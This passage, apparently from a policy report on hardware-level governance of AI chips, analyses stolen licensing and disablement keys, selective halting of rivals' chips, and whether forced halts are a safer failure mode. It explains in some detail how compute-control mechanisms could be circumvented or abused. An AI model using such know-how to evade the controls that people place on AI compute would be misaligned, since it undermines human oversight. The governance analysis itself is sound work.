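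How much a stolen licensing key raises p also depends on the kind of agreement. If the agreement is based on verification, states only inspect one another, so a state that discovers cheating can use its own chips without restriction the same day. If the chips enforce the rules, the honest state stays bound until it gets new permissions or finds a way around the restrictions, while the cheating state can already use its chips freely. Aarne and Petrie therefore think agreements based on verification would probably be more stable, although they could collapse faster once somebody broke them.

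Operating licenses could also give each bloc of states the power to disable much of the others' AI computing. A bloc that was falling behind could threaten to use this power unless the leader slowed down or shared its technology. The arrangement has been compared to a less explosive version of a standoff in which states deter one another from racing ahead in AI.

Suppose two blocs, A and B, use chips that each need a current license from both blocs. If A steals B's licensing key, it can forge B's licenses for its own chips. B can then no longer stop A's chips, but A can still stop B's by withholding its own licenses. B might not discover the theft until it refused to renew A's licenses and A's chips kept running. In this design, a stolen licensing key gives A much the same power over B as a stolen disablement key would, without A having to send B's chips any command.

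If the blocs instead held halt commands against each other, a thief outside both blocs could use B's key to stop A's chips. A would see a valid command that seemed to come from B and might halt B's chips in return. The blocs would need another way to confirm who sent a command before responding.

### Stopping rivals selectively

A stolen disablement key can concentrate power because the thief chooses whose chips stop. If four AI companies each have a quarter of the chips and one of them halts the other three, it has all the working chips until they recover. If they recover in 10 days, its lead may not last. If the design allows slowdowns, a 10% slowdown that went unnoticed for 180 days would set the rivals back by 18 days of work. A command that destroyed their chips would give the thief the longest lead.

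The lawful holder of a disablement key could stop rivals in the same way, perhaps under a pretext. Aarne and Petrie warn that licenses tied to individual chips would give a government substantial power over the chips' users. They describe a more limited control in which a chip locks if it is too far from an approved server. Whoever owns the server can decide where chips may work but cannot single out one user's chips within a building. A thief who took over that control likewise could not stop one cloud customer in a building while sparing another.

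Requiring several countries to approve each halt would make selective halts harder, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that nobody has designed such a system in detail.

If a thief publishes a stolen licensing key, power spreads because the issuer can no longer shut down particular users. People who fear government control of AI more than misuse might consider that an improvement. Keeping the key secret concentrates power by giving the thief an advantage nobody else has, which is greatest when other countries or companies are obeying limits.

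### Is a forced halt the safer failure?

One argument for accepting the risk of a stolen disablement key is that stopped chips are safer than uncontrolled ones. A stopped chip cannot train a dangerous model and its owner can usually restart it later, whereas a released model may be impossible to recall. Expiry-based switches reflect the same preference, since they stop a chip when its license expires. Petrie gives the example of a leading AI company discovering that a common way of developing AI produces systems that seek power and can develop biological weapons. Stopping all large AI projects would then give people time to decide what to do.

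This argument is strongest when the halt is an accident that affects everyone. A lost licensing key or a broken network would stop both careful and careless developers. It would also stop hospitals and other services where a halt is itself dangerous, and it would interrupt some safety research, because testing AI models requires chips.

A thief who tried to halt every chip would affect lawful users more than smugglers if the commands reached a smaller share of the smuggled chips. In the earlier illustration, smugglers have 50,000 of a million chips, and commands reach 90% of the lawful chips but only 10% of the smuggled ones. The halt would leave 95,000 lawful chips and 45,000 smuggled ones running, raising the smuggled share of working chips from 5% to 32%. Unauthorized computing would fall, but there would also be far less lawful computing with which to detect or respond to misuse.

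A thief who chooses which chips to disable can make the outcome worse. Suppose a reckless developer has 20% of the world's AI chips and halts all the others. Total AI computing falls by 80%, but the most dangerous project continues at full speed. The thief has also stopped the developers most likely to notice a problem and warn others. If those developers expect the reckless one to keep its lead, they may skip safety tests when their chips work again.
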